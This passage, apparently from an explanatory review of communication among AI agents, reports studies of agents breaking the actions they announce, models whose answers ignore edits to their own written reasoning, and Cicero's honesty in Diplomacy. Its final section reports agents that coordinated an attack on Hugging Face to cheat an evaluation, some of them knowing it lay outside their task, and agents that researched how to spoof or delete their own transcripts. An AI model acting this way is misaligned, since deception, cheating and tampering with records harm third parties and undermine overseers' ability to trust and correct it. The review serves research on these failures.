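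In two of the models, they also found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished selfish messages from cooperative ones, and removed it whenever the player chose an action. Removing it from the layer where this had the largest effect raised Qwen's switching in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 6 to 70 per cent. They did not remove a random pattern for comparison, so the result shows that the choices depend on this pattern, but not that they depend on it because it distinguishes the messages.

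#### Whether agents do what they announce

The cheap-talk experiment can't show whether agents keep their word, because its prompts told players not to disclose their actions. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 keep theirs. In each round, five agents wrote private plans, announced their actions in turn and then acted. They played six games of ten rounds each.

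How often agents went against their announcements depended heavily on the game. In groups of five copies of the same model, Claude's rate ranged across games from 0 to 61.9 per cent, GPT's from 15.3 to 96.7 and Llama's from 10.2 to 98.6. Rates also changed with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, where diners split the bill and each gains by ordering the expensive meal, Claude went against every announcement in the first round and 6 per cent in the second.

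Agents sometimes broke their announcements without trying to exploit the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, GPT's agents announced the cheap meal and ordered the expensive one, which left everyone with a reward of 2.00. Llama's agents announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, and everyone earned 2.99, close to the 3.00 available when all order cheaply. Llama's agents hardly varied their announcements or their choices, so a listener could have predicted the choice equally well without the announcement.

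In mixed groups, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. The resulting gaps in reward appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. So although the models all used English, they did not agree on what an announcement commits the speaker to.

Shi and colleagues did not alter the announcements, so their results are better evidence of the senders' honesty than of what a particular announcement caused. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 per cent of the time the private plan already included an intention to break them. But the plan is also generated text, and the researchers accept that it may not reflect the process that produced the action.

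### Decisions that ignore their own record

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's own written record determines its decision. It used tasks in which a fixed rule turns the record into an answer. For example, a model grading a chemistry answer fills in a checklist of true-or-false items, each worth a set number of points, and then gives the total. If the researchers flip an item, the correct total changes, and a model that relies on the checklist should give the new one.

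The table shows how often the decisions of two of the larger models agreed with their records, before and after an edit.

| Task | Qwen3-235B, before | Qwen3-235B, after | Llama 3.1 70B, before | Llama 3.1 70B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | 83% | 83% | 70% | 77% |
| Checking factual claims | 45% | 12% | 81% | 74% |
| Checking statements against tables | 66% | 77% | 47% | 64% |
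| Predicting a program's output | 74% | 17% | 60% | 47% |

The clearest failure is Qwen's on the programming task. It wrote out the program's steps and usually gave an output that agreed with them, but when the researchers changed a value in those steps, its answer matched the edited version only 17 per cent of the time. The program was still in the prompt, so the model could work out the answer directly from it, and the unedited text would not have shown that it was doing so.

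Somov and colleagues base their main conclusion on a stricter measure, the share of cases in which the decision agrees with the record both before and after the edit. They treat any drop from the original agreement rate to this share as a sign of unfaithfulness, which overstates the problem for grading. On that task, Qwen's decisions agreed with the record 83 per cent of the time before the edit and 83 per cent after it, but agreed both times in only 70 per cent of cases. If its errors before and after were independent, we would expect 69 per cent (0.83 × 0.83) even if it had no tendency to ignore edits. Independent errors can't explain the drop on the programming task.

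Models were generally more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected an error, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to steer a system by correcting its notes. Telling models to trust the edited record above all else had inconsistent effects. It raised Qwen3-8B's stricter score on grading from 52 to 63 per cent but lowered its score on factual claims from 31 to 21 per cent.

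Having a separate program apply the rule nearly closed the gap in most cases. The model only had to copy the edited record into the program, which produced the decision. This is a practical way to make the record affect the decision, but it works because the model no longer makes that decision.

These models were reading their own notes rather than another agent's message. The difference matters when a hunter writes "The scout says room 3, so I will go to room 3" and then goes there. If swapping the scout's message changes both the note and the choice, the hunter may be acting on the note, or it may be reaching its decision by other means. To find out which, the experimenter has to edit the note alone.

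## Observation of agents in use

Outside controlled tasks, agents send far more messages, build up longer histories and use words in ways no researcher planned. The drawback is that nobody varies a message while holding the rest of the situation fixed.

The best-documented early case is Meta's Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy against people in an online league in 2022. In Diplomacy, seven players bargain before every turn and then submit their moves. Their promises are not binding, so the bargaining is cheap talk, as in the repeated games with short messages, except that the players can talk about anything.

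### How Cicero turned plans into English

Cicero wrote each English message from a plan in the game's notation. For instance, "F MAO - POR" sends a fleet from the Mid-Atlantic Ocean to Portugal. This notation is as discrete as a learned code, but the rules of the game fix its meaning, so each message had an exact plan to match.

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. To make a plan, Cicero first predicted every player's moves with a network that had learned from human games and that took in both the board and the conversation. It then adjusted the predictions, on the assumption that people mostly play as people usually do but lean towards moves that pay. The adjusted probability of a move a is proportional to

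τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the probability learned from human play, Q(a) is the move's expected value given what the others are likely to do, and λ sets how much weight habit gets. Suppose human games give a player a 20 per cent chance of attacking and an 80 per cent chance of holding still, and attacking is worth 0.1 more. With λ at 0.1, the chance of an attack rises to 40 per cent. Each player's best move depends on everyone else's, so Cicero repeated the calculation many times before choosing its own moves in response.

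The language model then received the moves Cicero planned to make and the moves it aimed to elicit from the recipient, and wrote a message to fit them. Cicero planned again as replies came in, so a conversation could change its moves. Filters discarded many candidate messages. Some caught nonsense and contradictions, and another removed messages that did not fit the plan. A further filter estimated how a message would affect the other players' moves and blocked those likely to hurt Cicero, such as one that gave away an attack. Cicero could therefore withhold its plans to attack, but its statements about its moves were supposed to be true when it sent them.

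In the league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. This is a strong result for the whole system, but it doesn't separate the contribution of its English messages from that of its planning, as Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) point out in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*.

### Whether its words matched its moves

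Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 more games, with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people knew they would face a bot. Cicero won 20 of the games.

The researchers trained a parser to extract promised and proposed moves from messages. They counted a commitment as broken if the promised move was missing from the sender's final orders. They also asked people to enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and took Cicero's planned moves from its logs. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move but had not planned it before the talks.

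| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Suggestions that persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. Their percentages make the gap look bigger than it was, because they are shares of all messages rather than of promises, and Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, compared with 107 for people. Per seat, Cicero broke 1.3 commitments a game and people broke 1.4. The parser was also unreliable at detecting broken commitments. Only about half of those it flagged were real, and it missed nearly three in ten of the real ones. It could not detect a betrayed alliance if the players had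 never named a particular move.

A player may break a commitment without having lied, for example by sincerely promising a move and then needing the unit to defend against someone else. A more direct check for lies by Cicero is to compare each message with Cicero's plan at the time it was sent.

*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive behaviour by AI systems, uses individual transcripts. In one, Cicero, playing France, made a commitment that, according to the survey, it never intended to keep. In another, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and in a third it told a human player that it had a girlfriend. These cases show that Meta's efforts to make Cicero honest sometimes failed, though hand-picked examples can't show how often. The girlfriend claim is the most instructive, because conditioning messages on planned moves can only constrain statements about moves.

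People marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of each other's. These judgements are poor evidence of lying, because recipients caught only five of the 45 lies that senders admitted to in messages between people. Marking 7.1 per cent of those messages at random would have caught about three.

### Whether its words changed anyone's moves

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. The researchers had recorded players' plans before the talks began, so they could see when a player changed course, which an ordinary message log can't show. They couldn't tell why the player changed, because someone who adopts France's suggestion may have had the same advice from Italy or may have reconsidered on their own.

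The comparison may also be a little unfair to Cicero. The moves it planned for a recipient were ones it had already rated fairly likely, so some of its suggestions probably matched what the player already meant to do and could not count as persuasion.

One part of the study did alter the messages. In each of 180 games among seven copies of Cicero, four copies stayed silent and three could talk. The talkers used ordinary English in a third of the games and sent only messages about game actions in another third. In the rest, they sent messages picked at random from old human games. The talkers did best with messages about game actions, gaining 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than with random messages, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing as France rather than Russia gained 2.8 more centres.

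So most of Cicero's strength in these games came from its planning. But the interval does not rule out a gain of nearly one centre, and copies of the same planner can predict each other fairly well without talking. People are harder to predict, so messages might matter more against them. Replacing some of Cicero's messages in games with people would test this.

### Emergence's simulated towns

A game with Cicero took about three hours. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluations of agents are too much like exams, because they give a score after minutes or hours but autonomous systems may run for weeks or months. Their New York company, Emergence, builds simulated towns in which agents hold roles, accumulate memories and use more than 120 tools.

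Emergence published the results of its second run in September 2026. Ten agents lived in each of eight towns for 16 days. Seven of the towns each ran on a single company's model, and the eighth ran on a mixture. The agents coined expressions, though nobody told them to or rewarded them for it. GlossoGen, which Schmidt Sciences presented in the same week, instead put its agents under pressure to be brief. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) gives meanings and counts for several of the Emergence agents' expressions.

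| Expression | Town | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ledger remembers who | Mistral | What you do is on record and will count against you | Nearly 5,000 |
| cold read | Mixed models | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |
| name-first | Claude | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting your name to it | 1,065 |
| clean null | GPT | A verified absence of a signal, treated as evidence | 863 |

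News coverage focused on the share of messages that people could not understand. Within days this share neared 55 per cent in the Gemini town and 50 per cent in the GPT town, and passed 40 per cent in the Claude town. It reached 20 per cent in the DeepSeek town and stayed below 5 per cent in the Qwen and Mistral towns for almost the whole run, while the Grok town collapsed on the fourth day.

These shares depend on who is reading. Fernández de Lis writes that the researchers could not understand the messages, and SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) reports that human reviewers could not follow them. Neither account specifies how much of the earlier conversation a judge had read or how many judges had to agree, and both could change the shares a lot. For example, a Claude agent described a document as "a paper that ate three cold hands", which is baffling on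 its own but means, to somebody who knows what a cold read is, that the paper survived three independent reviews.

A high share also doesn't necessarily mean a lot of invention. The most repeated expression in the table comes from the Mistral town, which is one of the easiest to read.

#### "Secret language" or jargon

Typical headlines include Euronews' *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Agents Are Talking in Secret Codes Humans Can't Understand* (2026). Such headlines resemble the 2017 coverage of Facebook's negotiation agents. The El País headline also gave the agents a motive, which was to shut humans out.

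Andrea Baronchelli, a physicist who has studied for two decades how groups settle on shared words, interprets the results more cautiously in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026). Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon with no clear referent, but the study doesn't show that the agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose. Tony Thorne, who directs an archive of slang at King's College London, read the transcripts for the Guardian. SmarterArticles quotes him describing a mixture of "poetic language, technical language and standard metaphor".

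The modest reading fits the evidence better. A secret language needs insiders who understand it, and the published share measures only whether outsiders do. The researchers could not interpret "mouthless action-change", but it may have meant nothing definite to the other agents either. A simple test would be to ask agents from the same town what a message refers to, and then ask agents that run on the same model but have never been in the town. If the first group agree on the meaning and the second group can't work it out, the town has a private vocabulary. If neither group agrees, the message was just obscure.

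By December the "secret language" in the headlines was also being called neuralese. *What to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports a warning from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that agents talk to each other in a language of their own. The Emergence agents' messages consisted mostly of familiar words, unlike the neuralese that Andreas and colleagues translated, and a reader can learn what "clean null" means by following the conversation.

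#### What the phrases made agents do

Counts of use show that a phrase spread, but not whether it changed what agents did. According to SmarterArticles, the towns had a reputation system. An agent that reads "ledger remembers who" and then keeps a promise may be responding to the phrase or to the reputation score it describes. The same problem arose with the hunter that could hear the noise through the wall.

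An experimenter could alter the messages here too, by copying a town partway through the run, replacing the phrase in one copy with neutral text of the same length, and seeing whether agents there break more promises. The experimenter would need to run each version several times. Emergence ran each town only once, as Baronchelli notes, and ten agents that imitate each other amount to one observation. The gap between Gemini's 55 per cent and Mistral's 5 may reflect the models or which phrases happened to catch on in the first few days.

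Long records let researchers see when a word becomes part of the agents' tools. Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, describes a study that traced newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated towns and from Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. Most names stayed local. "Clean null" went further, because an agent made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. The expression then stood for whatever the tool counted as a proper test with no effect, and a reader would have to inspect the tool to know what that was. Agents in the towns built 50 shared tools, 29 of which were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents. It would be hard to plan for a word becoming part of a tool in a short referential game, where words can only pick out objects.

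The same study's experiment with featureless objects did have a comparison group. Some agents labelled the objects "red" and "green" although they had no information about colour. In the last 20 rounds, two agents from the same population used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time. Agents from different populations did so 16 per cent of the time, even after the researchers paired up the objects to maximise agreement. A reviewer checking for unintelligible messages wouldn't flag "red", so a low share of opaque messages doesn't prove that people understand what the agents mean.

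#### An unplanned use

In July 2026, agents running in OpenAI evaluations found a shared message board. Some of them used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to cheat an evaluation. Baronchelli cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents used the words HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions on shared infrastructure, and some began signing their messages cryptographically after they met impersonators. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task but joined in because helping the group seemed useful.

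The designer of a signalling game would not have thought to include most of this. Baronchelli judges that the conventions helped the agents to organise but did not cause the attack. That is plausible, but it is based on an interpretation of what happened rather than a test. An agent that stopped after a HOLD may have done so because it noticed that the resource was busy, not because of the message. Sending a HOLD when the agent had no other reason to pause would show whether the message itself makes it stop.

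Observers also need a complete record. According to a Microsoft report that Baronchelli discusses, agents in the incident researched how to spoof, edit or delete their own transcripts.
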